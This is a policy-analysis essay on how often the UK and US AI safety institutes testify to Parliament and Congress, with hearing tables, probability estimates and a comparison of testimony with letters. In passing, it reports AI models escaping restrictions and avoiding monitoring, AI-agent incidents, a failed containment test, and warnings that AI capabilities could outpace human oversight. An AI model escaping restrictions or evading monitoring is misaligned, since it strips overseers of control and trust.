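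The same budget would cut NIST's total funding by more than half, from about $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026, so it is less drastic than it looks. The President would also abolish a $175 million programme that helps smaller manufacturers. CAISI would grow while NIST as a whole shrank, and a NIST director might have been able to tell members whether CAISI could still rely on the agency's laboratories.

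Kratsios talked in January about an overemphasis on frontier models, but in July he spoke of the "important work of testing and evaluation of these models". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering a friendlier question.

Kratsios may have been helping to run CAISI when he told the committee that it needed money. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited him and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly about six months earlier. If Kratsios accepted at the time, he would have been better informed than an ordinary proxy witness, but also less detached. FedScoop's account of the hearing does not mention any such role. Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request to keep new models from the British institute.

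The committee had learned of the attack on Hugging Face the day before the hearing, when OpenAI, the company responsible, disclosed it. Obernolte said the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. It gave the committee an actual harm to discuss, six months after Kratsios had warned against regulating hypothetical ones.

### Where the bill came from

Obernolte's interest in a permanent centre goes back at least to the 2024 House task force, which he led with the Democrat Ted Lieu. He told the January hearing that the task force's report had 89 recommendations, including strengthening the science of AI evaluation and standards. The task force reported while Kelly was still director, so her institute may have briefed its members privately. No one has found any public testimony by her that could have contributed to the report.

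By June 2026 the proposal had become a separate bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The committee approved it and nine other AI bills on 25 June. The chairman's short speech, *Opening statement of Chairman Brian Babin at full committee markup*, referred to the Action Plan, the executive order that came with it, and the January hearing with Kratsios, which Babin said had explored what Congress could do to build on the plan. He argued that the bill would help protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attack and keep the United States ahead in AI research and evaluation. He did not cite any CAISI tests or staff.

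The testimony cited in support of the bill was Kratsios's. Babin used it to show that the committee and the White House wanted the same things. It cannot have given Obernolte the idea, because he had announced his plan in January before Kratsios spoke, and Kratsios then avoided saying whether he agreed with it.

Members also brought other bills to the January hearing. Vince Fong thanked Kratsios for working with him on H.R. 5351, an AI education bill, and McBride asked for support for her documentation bill. Fong's bill was among the ten in June. So was one very close to what McBride had described, which tells NIST to run a pilot programme on voluntary resources for documenting AI models. The committee went ahead with it even though Kratsios had been lukewarm about her idea. These members seem to have used the hearing more to win over the administration than to find out what to put in a bill.

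The committee lacked information on at least two points, CAISI's funding and its staffing. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment after admitting that nobody could yet know what CAISI needed to do its job. The bill capped the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and Roll Call reported that he also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap, because the right number was not clear.

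A director of CAISI would have been the natural person to ask how many people it takes to test one model properly and how many models will need testing next year. The answers would not have been neutral, since directors usually want more funding, and clearance rules might have prevented the director from requesting a precise amount. But the director could have described the workload factually, and members could have worked out a figure from that.

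Lack of information was one obstacle, and Babin appears to have seen votes outside the committee as another. He told the committee that the right figure might be even higher than the amendments proposed, but that members should not set it in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. A witness from CAISI might have told members what the centre needed, but could have done little to win the rest of the House over to a larger sum.

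A draft of the bill dated 16 June, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own. The study would also recommend how much funding the centre should have and whether it needed more powers. Both the House and Senate committees would receive any such study within 30 days. A committee could also put these questions to a director at a hearing, though a study might answer them more thoroughly.

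### Did the DeepSeek evaluation do the work of a witness?

In his opening statement to the committee in January, Obernolte cited one piece of CAISI's work, commending its "strong report last fall" on the national security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. He sponsored the bill, so this is the best sign that the centre's work helped win it support in Congress.

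Obernolte used the report only to show that the centre was doing good work. He did not quote a finding from it, and nobody else at the hearing mentioned it. A published evaluation can show good work about as well as a witness can, and perhaps better, because members can see the finished work instead of taking a director's word for it.

The report was less useful when members asked about the Chinese models themselves. Sheri Biggs said that China had more than a dozen open-weight models on the market and asked what risk they posed to American dominance. Kratsios answered that China was giving its models away because it was behind, and that an open release was the obvious way to get users for a "suboptimal" product. He then discussed American efforts to build open models, but did not mention DeepSeek or the evaluation of it by a federal agency that Obernolte had praised at the start of the session.

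Biggs had asked mainly about markets, so Kratsios was not dodging a question about safety. But the government had tested his claim that the Chinese models were behind, and a member of the testing team would have known how far behind they were and on which tasks. By January, DeepSeek and its competitors had had several months to improve their models, and the team could also have said how much had changed since the autumn.

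Babin also did not cite the DeepSeek report in his June speech. He could naturally have done so when he warned that the Chinese Communist Party was investing heavily in AI, but he instead gave figures for investment and for the share of leading researchers who work in the United States. The evaluation may have influenced members or their staff in private, but neither man's public case for the bill relies on its findings.

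By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, so it could no longer count on making a good impression this way. Seven months earlier, the President's budget had asked for money to publish evaluations of frontier models. If CAISI neither publishes nor testifies, Congress has to rely on private briefings or on what the White House and the companies choose to tell it.

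### After the committee vote

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, and was pressing for a committee vote in September. He was responding to the July attack on Hugging Face. He had asked Kratsios about risk in January, but only in general terms, and got a general answer before OpenAI's disclosure gave him a specific problem to address in legislation.

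Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also responded to AI safety incidents in a letter to the White House on 13 October, the day Henry de Zoete appeared before MPs in London. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wrote that companies and security researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped restrictions, avoided monitoring or done other unexpected things. The senators wanted CAISI to have the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models, and the government to be able to test those models independently for serious national security risks.

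Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, and Rounds is a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Both wanted a stronger CAISI, and they addressed the letter to two officials above it, Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chaired a White House task force on superintelligence. That choice was probably realistic, given who was reported to be managing the centre by then.

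The centre's supporters have not agreed on a name for it. Obernolte's bill would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. The administration has since added "Super Intelligence" to the name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. Names are easy to change in a draft, but Congress would also have to combine the two bills into one text before the President could sign it.

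The last confirmed step for Obernolte's bill is the committee vote in June, and there is no known vote by the full House. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

The centre's bill could still become law as part of a larger one. Babin recalled in January that the committee's National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had passed inside the annual defence bill, and the centre could get its statute the same way. Obernolte has also been working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would combine the centre with safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The override could be a serious problem. The committee voted unanimously for the centre alone, but the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, as Beyer reminded Kratsios. In such a package,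 the centre's chances would depend mostly on the argument over states' powers, and its test results would hardly matter.

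## Did appearances fall after the 2025 refocus?

If only public sessions with a serving institute leader count, the UK institute made no known appearances before the 2025 refocus and one after it, in October 2026. The US institute made none in either period. There is therefore no evidence that appearances fell, and one hearing is too little to show that they have begun to rise.

### What counts as an appearance

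A serving leader is anyone who was director, chair, chief technology officer or chief scientist, permanent or acting, on the day they testified. Proxy witnesses and former leaders are in the table below but not in the total.

Neither count includes written evidence or private briefings, because outsiders cannot tally them reliably. A department usually submits written evidence for the government as a whole, so a contribution from the institute may not carry its name. Committees do not routinely publish lists of their private briefings. The two known possible cases are both British: the department's evidence to the human rights committee, and the meeting that the Business Committee requested in July 2026.

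Ian Hogarth is a borderline case because he testified as chair of the Taskforce shortly before it became the institute. If the Taskforce is included, the UK total is one appearance before the refocus and one after.

Some sessions are only possible proxy sessions, because the witness lists show who attended but not whether anyone discussed the institute. One was part of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Another is the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), and a third is the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's one-off hearing with Michelle Donelan while she was technology secretary.

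| Date | Committee | Witness | Post held | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | | | | |
| 12 Sept 2023 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Ian Hogarth | Chair, Frontier AI Taskforce | Taskforce leader |
| 8 Nov 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Matt Clifford, Emran Mian | Prime Minister's summit representative; director general, DSIT | Proxy |
| 28 Nov 2023 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Viscount Camrose, Lizzie Greenhalgh, Sam Cannicott | Minister for AI; deputy directors, DSIT | Proxy |
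| 13 Dec 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Michelle Donelan, Sarah Munby | Technology secretary; permanent secretary | Possible proxy |
| 2023 or 2024 | Communications and Digital Committee | Michelle Donelan, Emran Mian | Technology secretary; director general, DSIT | Possible proxy |
| 5 Nov 2024 | Lords Science and Technology Committee | Peter Kyle, Alexandra Jones, Emran Mian | Technology secretary; directors general, DSIT | Possible proxy |
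| 3 Dec 2024 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Peter Kyle, Sarah Munby | Technology secretary; permanent secretary | Possible proxy |
| 2025–26 | Lords session on AI and copyright | Oliver Ilott | Director general for AI, DSIT | Former leader |
| 25 Feb 2026 | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI | Proxy |
| 3 Mar 2026 | Lords Science and Technology Committee | Liz Kendall, Lord Vallance, Emran Mian | Technology secretary; science minister; permanent secretary | Proxy |
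| 8 July 2026 | Business and Trade Committee | Kanishka Narayan, with two other ministers | Minister for AI | Proxy |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Geoffrey Irving | Co-founder and chief scientist, Resolution | Former leader |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | **Henry de Zoete** | **Director, AI Security Institute** | **Serving leader** |
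| **US** | | | | |
| Sept 2025 | Senate science and manufacturing subcommittee | Michael Kratsios | Director, White House science office | Possible proxy |
| 14 Jan 2026 | House research and technology subcommittee | Michael Kratsios | Director, White House science office | Proxy |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Senate nomination hearing | Arvind Raman | Nominee for director of NIST | Future leader |
| 22 July 2026 | House Science Committee | Michael Kratsios | Director, White House science office | Proxy |

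The Commons science committee also questioned Kendall and Mian twice (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2025 and 2026). Nobody raised the institute at either session, so neither is in the table.

All the American rows are dated after June 2025. Proxy testimony may have begun earlier, because the searches did not cover NIST's earlier directors.

The British count of zero is better supported. UK Parliament's *Positions* indexes the posts that committee witnesses have held, with the number of transcripts for each. In June 2026 it had no entry for the AI Safety Institute or the AI Security Institute, and none of the posts under DSIT was at the institute. It listed one transcript for the chair of the "Foundation Model Taskforce", an earlier name for Hogarth's Taskforce. A clerk could still have entered a witness under another version of the institute's name, so this check could have missed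 an appearance.

The UK total after the refocus would be two if Ilott was still director of the AI Security Institute when he appeared at the Lords session. The AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott* describes him as the institute's director, so he was running it after the name changed. At the session, though, he introduced himself only as the department's director general for AI.

### What the numbers can prove

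The earlier period starts in November 2023, when both institutes were set up. The later period starts when each institute was renamed, on 14 February 2025 in the UK and 3 June 2025 in the US, and runs to early December 2026.

| | Before | After | Monthly rate before | Monthly rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 0 in 15.5 months | 1 in 21.7 months | 0 | 0.05 |
| UK, with the Taskforce | 1 in about 22 months | 1 in 21.7 months | 0.05 | 0.05 |
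| US institute | 0 in 19 months | 0 in 18 months | 0 | 0 |

Even a much larger change in the figures would prove little. If UK leaders had testified three times before the refocus and once after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, but the comparison would be based on only four appearances.

But imagine that the underlying rate was constant and the four hearings simply fell at random. The earlier period makes up 15.5 of the 37.2 months, so each hearing had a 42% chance of landing in it. The chance that at least three of the four would do so is

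4 × 0.417³ × 0.583 + 0.417⁴ ≈ 0.20.

A drop of that size would happen about one time in five even if nothing had changed. For the chance to be below 5%, there would have to have been five appearances in the earlier period and one in the later.

The actual UK count is one hearing, held after the refocus. The later period covers 21.7 of the 37.2 months, so even at a constant rate, a single hearing had a 58% chance of falling in it and looking like a rise. Counting Ilott as a serving leader gives no hearings before the refocus and two after, which has a 34% chance at a constant rate. Including the Taskforce instead makes the two periods almost equally long, with one appearance in each, which shows no change.

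The same figures do not rule out a real change either. If UK leaders testified once a year on average, there would still be a 27% chance of seeing no appearances in the first 15.5 months. The refocus could have doubled or halved the rate, and counts this small would not show it. A rise would be hard to put down to chance only if there were at least six appearances in the later period and none in the earlier one.

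These calculations also treat hearings as independent, which they are not. One alarming incident can prompt several committees to call the same person within weeks, and a committee may invite a witness back during a long inquiry. This clustering makes large swings more likely even when the average rate is constant, so the evidence is weaker still than the calculations suggest.

A missing transcript would affect the result more than these calculations do. One undiscovered appearance from 2024 would turn the apparent rise into no real change, and two would turn it into an apparent fall.

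The numbers are slightly larger for proxy testimony, in which witnesses from outside the institute discussed it. Such witnesses are known to have discussed it at two UK sessions before the refocus and three after, or about 0.13 and 0.14 sessions a month. They may also have discussed it at four other sessions before the refocus. If they did so at all four, the counts would be six before and three after, but a difference like that would still have about a 12% chance of arising if the rate had stayed constant. Committees do not seem to have heard much less about the institute after the refocus, though they heard about it from ministers and their officials.

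### Elections and empty posts

Appearances did not fall after the refocus, but there were few in either period, partly because of the British general election of 2024. Parliament dissolved at the end of May, and Commons committees did not have members again until the autumn. Without those five months in the earlier period, the chance that the single UK appearance would come after the refocus rises from 58% to 67%.

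The election cannot account for the seven months before it, when the institute already existed and two committees were studying AI for at least part of that time. Research Professional News reported that the Commons committee cared enough about the institute to urge the next government to keep empowering it to recruit. Yet the committee's known witnesses on the government's side that winter were Clifford, Mian, Donelan and Munby.

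It does help explain the end of 2024. New committees generally want to question new ministers, and both science committees heard from Kyle within a month of each other that autumn. By the time these introductory sessions were over, the refocus was only weeks away.

Vacancies explain little in the UK, because at most times a committee had somebody to invite. Hogarth chaired the institute from its first days, Ilott was its director in 2025, and de Zoete was director by September 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which both signed, shows that there were two directors by the end of November. An appearance by a chief scientist would also have counted.

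The US post was empty much more often. Elizabeth Kelly was appointed (The Washington Times, 2024) three months after the institute was announced, and no lasting successor is known between her departure and Chris Fall's arrival. A permanent director was therefore in post for about 12 of the 19 months before the institute was renamed, but only about 3 of the 18 months after.

American testimony did not fall, though that would have been a good reason for it to. There is no known testimony from Kelly's year either, even though she had plenty to discuss. Insurance Journal (2025) credits her with agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. She also took questions in public, as the transcript of her think-tank appearance, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, shows.

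The lack of hearings is still not very surprising, because Kelly and Fall together had about 15 months in the job. If directors testified once a year on average, there would be a 29% chance of no hearings in that time.

The same problem applies to the change of administration. There is no known testimony from President Biden's term, so there is no baseline from which to measure a drop. Even if appearances had dropped in the summer of 2025, it would be almost impossible to say whether the cause was President Trump taking office in January, Kelly leaving in February or the institute's change of name in June.

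### Ministers speaking for the institute

Ministers' preference for answering Parliament themselves fits the British record better than elections or vacancies do, because ministers showed it throughout the period. Camrose gave evidence in November 2023, Kyle promised in 2025 to update both Houses himself, and Narayan made a statement in September 2026.

Ministers could bring institute staff to hearings, and they often brought officials. Ilott sat beside Kendall at the session on AI and copyright, but he was there in his new job. No minister is known to have sat next to a serving institute leader, including in October 2026.

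This habit explains why appearances were few both before and after the February 2025 refocus, but it does not suggest that the refocus had an effect. There was no earlier practice of sending the institute's leaders to Parliament, so a new policy of keeping the institute away would not have ended one.

In Washington, Kratsios filled much the same role, but committees had their own reasons to call him. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* introduced the January 2026 hearing as one about the administration's AI strategy, and the July hearing was about the President's science budget, so neither was mainly about the centre.

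### Refused, or never invited?

The titles of the British sessions suggest that committees mostly asked for someone else. Several sessions were about the work of the technology secretary or the department, so a minister was the natural witness. Chi Onwurah's House of Commons letter about AI incidents in September 2026 also went to Narayan, not de Zoete.

The best evidence would be the committees' invitations and the replies to them. If a committee named the director and the department offered a minister instead, that would be a substitution, which the Cabinet Office's rules allow. If the committee only asked the department for "a witness", it would be unfair to call the minister's appearance a refusal. Both cases would look the same in a transcript, which shows only who came.

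The only public correspondence of this kind is Byrne's complaint of September 2026, in which Byrne did not accuse the institute of refusing. De Zoete testified about three months after the first request, though it took a public complaint and considerable persistence.

A series of incidents caused by AI agents over the summer explains the timing of that appearance more simply than the change of name 20 months earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its new inquiry after what it called "another week of high-profile public friction over AI safety", and MPs kept pressing to hear from the institute until it appeared.

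No other committee is known to have complained publicly about failing to get an institute witness. This is weak evidence that the other committees did not ask for one, since a chair who was refused would have good reason to publicise it. However, a clerk might have telephoned the department, learned that a minister would come instead, and never sent a formal invitation.

There is even less evidence from Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives record of an AI hearing chaired by Nancy Mace in the 2025–26 Congress lists witnesses including the president of the Consumer Technology Association and a think-tank economist. The minority's witness was Nicol Turner Lee, a governance scholar. Members of both parties evidently chose outside experts, but the list does not show whether anyone had approached CAISI first.

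Any of three records would settle the matter for a particular hearing: an invitation letter from a chair, a reply from the Commerce Department's legislative affairs office, or a member's remark on the record that the agency had declined to send its director. None is known for the US institute under any of its names, so there is no basis for saying that its directors refused to testify or that the administration stopped them.

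## Does testimony achieve anything that letters and published reports do not?

Testimony has an advantage over letters and reports when MPs want to know something that the writer chose not to mention. For delivering a finding, a letter or report can do as well as a witness, and often better. The institutes can publish their results, or write to a minister who passes them on. In November 2026 MPs heard parts of a letter from the UK institute's two directors within a day, because the Prime Minister read them aloud to a committee. Henry de Zoete's own appearance seven weeks earlier is much less well documented.

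### What research on committees can show

To measure what Commons select committees achieve, Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven departmental committees from 1997 to 2010 and conducted more than 50 interviews with people inside Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, they estimated that select committees as a whole produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in that time, with about 19,000 recommendations and conclusions aimed at central government. The government accepted around 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar proportion.

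A 40% success rate is surprisingly good, given that many people assume ministers ignore these reports. But about 40% of the recommendations asked only for a small change or for an existing policy to continue, and only about a fifth concerned flagship policies. A committee can raise its success rate by asking for less. Compulsory access to AI models would be a large change to a policy that ministers of both parties have defended since 2023, so its chances are probably below average.

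Russell and Benton also thought that counting recommendations misses much of a committee's influence. In the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*, Benton cited the Health Committee, which helped sway the debate on a smoking ban in 2005. She thought deterrence mattered even more. Officials often ask themselves how a decision would look to a committee, and may drop a bad one before anyone outside government hears of it.

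If staff at the AI institute think this way, the prospect of a hearing could have made them more careful even if no director gave evidence, though transcripts would not show this. But the effect depends on officials believing that a committee might call them, and only one committee is known to have questioned a serving leader in the institute's first three years.

Russell and Benton's study cannot settle whether oral evidence is better than written evidence, because it followed recommendations, and a single recommendation may draw on a witness, written submissions and newspaper reports. Publicity does not settle the question either. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, which examined the 2010–15 parliament, found that several committees had clearly raised their public profile, but that it was less clear whether they had more effect on government.

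For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled data on about 74,000 congressional committee hearings and 755,000 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. They found that different types of witness supply different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect where committees look for it. A committee that hears a White House adviser instead of someone who runs the tests may therefore get a different kind of evidence. Their data describe the information that reaches Congress but don't show whether it changed a law.

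### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, dated their letter to Andy Burnham 29 November 2026. It is four pages long, according to the government's publication page. On 30 November, Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other select committees question the Prime Minister. The committee's transcript lists Liam Byrne and Chi Onwurah among the members present.

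Byrne asked how Burnham planned to deal with AI-enabled attacks and with systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe (Q3). Burnham read out two passages. In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was accelerating development, though how far it would go was "highly uncertain". In the second, they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quotes a further passage in which the directors found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

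Between two heavily hedged passages that he quoted from the institute's directors, Burnham said that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The official transcript prints this outside the quotation marks, as his own comment, but The Straits Times attributes it to the institute. Although the error is small, it presented a politician's firmer claim to readers abroad as the institute's finding. If de Zoete or Burnikell had been in the room, an MP could have asked how much closer the prospect had come and what the evidence was.

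Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, transparency from developers, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency.

The letter is unlikely to have inspired much of this policy, since one day is little time to produce so much. Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office also mentions his conversations with the institute over the preceding days. The directors' letter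 probably set out for publication what they had already told him. He also had another reason to act, since he told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions that Friday.

Comparing the letter with de Zoete's testimony therefore doesn't show that letters work better. The directors wrote to the one person who could set up a Cabinet committee, when he already wanted to make an announcement, whereas de Zoete spoke in October to a committee of backbenchers who could only make recommendations. The letter also got much of its public attention from a hearing, where Burnham said it "felt right" to start the conversation in front of the committee. He followed up in writing the same day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

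Burnham acted as a proxy witness when he read the institute's words to MPs. Including his appearance, there have been four known UK sessions of that kind since the institute was renamed, which is too few to show a trend.

### Did Burnham take his principles from MPs?

Byrne welcomed the four principles and told Burnham that they "echo a lot of the principles that we set out" in the Business Committee's report, published 12 days earlier. That evening, Byrne (2026) went a little further in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, writing that the Prime Minister had "picked up" the principles, which suggests that he drew on the report.

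Each of Burnham's principles has a counterpart on the contents page of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, but the committee generally wanted legal force, which Burnham did not mention when he set out his principles.

| Burnham's principle | Nearest headings in the MPs' report | What the principle lacks |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | Enforceable containment; power to stop | A legal power for government to halt a model |
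| Developers are open about risks and report incidents rapidly | Pre-release safety evidence; mandatory incident reporting | A legal duty to report |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs | Independent verification; statutory powers for model access | A right of access |
| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | A rule for models that anyone can download |

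Three of the committee's ten gaps have no clear counterpart: the definition of acceptable harm, protection for whistleblowers, and liability and redress for people whom AI has harmed.

Byrne's next question happened to produce the best evidence of where the principles came from. He asked what Burnham could say about his conversations with the companies. Burnham replied that his comments were not off the cuff, and credited talks with the leading labs, including Anthropic, along with the institute and other leaders. He said some people in the labs had told the government that intervention was needed. He did not credit the committee's report. He used the word "guardrails", which is in the report's title, but called it "President Trump's phrase".

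A politician may have reasons to cite company bosses and foreign leaders rather than a backbench committee, so the omission does not prove that the report had no effect. Officials preparing Burnham for questions from Byrne would surely have looked at what Byrne's committee had just published. They may have given the Prime Minister something to say on each of the report's main subjects, which would be the kind of anticipation that Russell and Benton described. But reporting, verification and control were already familiar ideas, so the likeness between the two lists is weak evidence of who influenced whom. The committee had listed incident reporting as a subject for questions in September, and the institute had proposed technical standards for developers in October.

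It is therefore fair to say that Burnham's four principles "echo" the committee's report, but there is no evidence that Burnham "picked up" the principles from it. Only the report's provisions on legal powers would distinguish it from the general discussion, and the principles did not include them. Byrne will have a much stronger claim if ministers adopt those powers in their formal response and give the committee's reasons.

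### How one cyber finding reached Parliament

The institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months reached Parliament more simply, through a written statement. The institute published the estimate in May 2026, and Narayan repeated it in a statement to the Commons on 7 September, with a linked statement in the Lords. No committee report is known to have used the figure. The Business Committee's November report expresses the same concern without it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out a week after the statement, but its summary is about discrimination, privacy and redress, where a measure of hacking ability would be of little use.

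Parliament received this finding without any institute leader having to testify. The people who produced the official test result passed it to the minister, who passed it to both Houses, apparently without any change in its meaning.

An earlier version of the institute's cyber results came out less directly, through a letter and a trade press report. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. The trade journalist Quinn summarised their message as AI's cyber capabilities doubling every four months, according to recent testing by the institute. The figure published a month later was five months.

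The gap is larger than it may seem, because over two years a quantity that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Both figures could be right if the institute used different tasks, different models or a different starting date. It may also have measured something other than task length in April. Readers of the ministers' letter and the September statement cannot tell whether any of these explains the difference. Someone from the testing team could have explained it briefly, and could also have said what "reliably" means. The definition matters because a model can handle longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time than if it has to succeed nine times out of ten.

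The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is a fuller source for legislators. It brings together results from several kinds of test and names policymakers first among the people who need to understand the pace of AI. Burnikell and Geoffrey Irving are among its contributors. The institute compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. It also tested whether models had skills that could lead to dangerous abilities, could do simplified versions of AI research, and could copy themselves across computers.

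Almost a year before Burnham read out the warning about AI building AI, any MP could have looked up the tests of AI research that the institute was using to measure progress towards it. A published report is more useful for tracking that progress than an hour of oral evidence, because members can return to it, compare it with the next edition and show it to an independent expert.

Legislators still have to know what to ask next. If a model can write an expert's laboratory protocol, for instance, a novice may still be unable to follow it, and results on simplified research tasks don't establish how much the model would speed up a company's real research. Onwurah's questions to Narayan in February 2026 suggest how a hearing can fail to build on a report. She asked about a published finding on jailbreaks, but Narayan was a minister and could not add to it.

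### The case for questioning the director

A person writing a letter can choose what to leave out. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked Narayan about reporting rules and voluntary commitments. In his written statement three days later, Narayan gave a good account of the incidents and explained that the institute had stopped all relevant activity after its own failed test in July, and was now tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. But he did not describe any reporting rules or say whether voluntary commitments were enough. The statement was not formally a reply to Onwurah, and he may have answered her separately, though no such answer is known.

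Byrne learned even less from a letter later that month. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week, and enclosed an article he had published in *The Times* to explain the government's approach. In July, Charlie Maynard needed only six oral questions to get the same minister to say that the government could not stop a dangerous model.

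Correspondence can work if MPs persist, and a considered answer can be better than a quick one. Letters are especially suited to obtaining a number or a document. Peers learned the true split of the institute's first budget from a minister's letter, after two witnesses had given them vaguer answers in person. Byrne's exchange with Anthropic over the missing passages of METR's report produced a reasoned refusal within a week, but the company had that week to choose its wording, and Byrne needed another letter to ask the obvious next question. Testimony is more useful when the first answer is evasive or ambiguous, as when Narayan had to explain whether Britain's access covered all the models or only some.

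The second argument for testimony is that it lets MPs check the institute's independence. Ministers rely on the institute's reputation for impartial testing, and MPs can examine that reputation by asking the director how a result was obtained and who saw it before publication. However, the November letter suggests that independence can also be shown in writing. It told a Prime Minister who wants Britain to benefit from AI that existing safety techniques might not be good enough, and the public could read it the next day.

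The directors' letter became public only because Burnham wanted it published. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked the institute to publish it, and it supported an announcement he had already decided to make. The directors may have written other letters that were less convenient. A committee chooses when to ask for a hearing and what to ask about, although a minister has a say in who attends. If the directors' view of the risk differs from the government's, a committee is more likely than a press office to discover it.

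Testimony can also hold the institute accountable for its own mistakes. After the failed test in July, Narayan told the House that the institute had enabled internet access "by design", but did not say who had approved that design. Constitutionally, Narayan answers for the institute and can be questioned about it, but he was not there. The person who runs the tests can explain why a risk looked acceptable at the time, and the public can judge whether the explanation is convincing. Institute staff may also plan the next test more carefully if they expect to have to explain it publicly.

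### What testimony might cost

The most practical objection to testimony is that companies could stop cooperating with the institutes. A developer that expects its weaknesses to come up in a televised hearing has a good reason to share less, and informing MPs in this way would then make the public less safe.

So far there is no evidence that testimony has made companies trust the institute less. In September, *The Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. De Zoete had not yet given evidence to anyone. Two companies refused access later that month, reportedly because the White House had asked them to. Trust can evidently fail without a committee hearing, and MPs would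 learn of the failure sooner if they heard regularly from the institute. A director could also describe access in general terms, such as how many days the testers usually get, without exposing a particular company's weakness. Still, one hearing in October is not enough to show that the objection is wrong, and a developer that became more guarded because of a hearing would be unlikely to say so.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. DSIT recognised when it founded the institute that testing for national security risks requires very sensitive knowledge. A director cannot explain in public which step of a biological protocol a model got right.

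A closed session or a private memorandum would inform members, but not an outside expert who might spot an error. A stronger reason for testifying in public is that many of the questions MPs have struggled with can be answered without revealing secrets. They wanted to know whether the institute had finished testing a model before its release, and whether safeguards were getting harder to break. Publishing the rate at which models improve at cyber tasks did not help anyone attack a computer. The director could decline the few questions whose answers might help an attacker.

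The strongest objection is that a serving official must support ministers' policy. If a director cannot tell MPs that the law should change, MPs may learn little more than they would from the minister, who can at least discuss the merits of the policy. A hearing could even mislead MPs, who might take a director's silence as agreement that voluntary access is sufficient. Ministers could then cite the session as expert support.

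This is a good reason not to ask a director whether Britain needs an AI bill, but a weaker reason not to ask about tests. The Osmotherly Rules leave officials much freer to discuss facts, and ministers have repeatedly lacked or left out facts such as whether the institute employed ethicists and how many days its staff had with a model. A committee that wants to hear the case for legislation can ask a former official such as Irving, who has more freedom to make it, and then ask the serving director whether Irving's facts are right.
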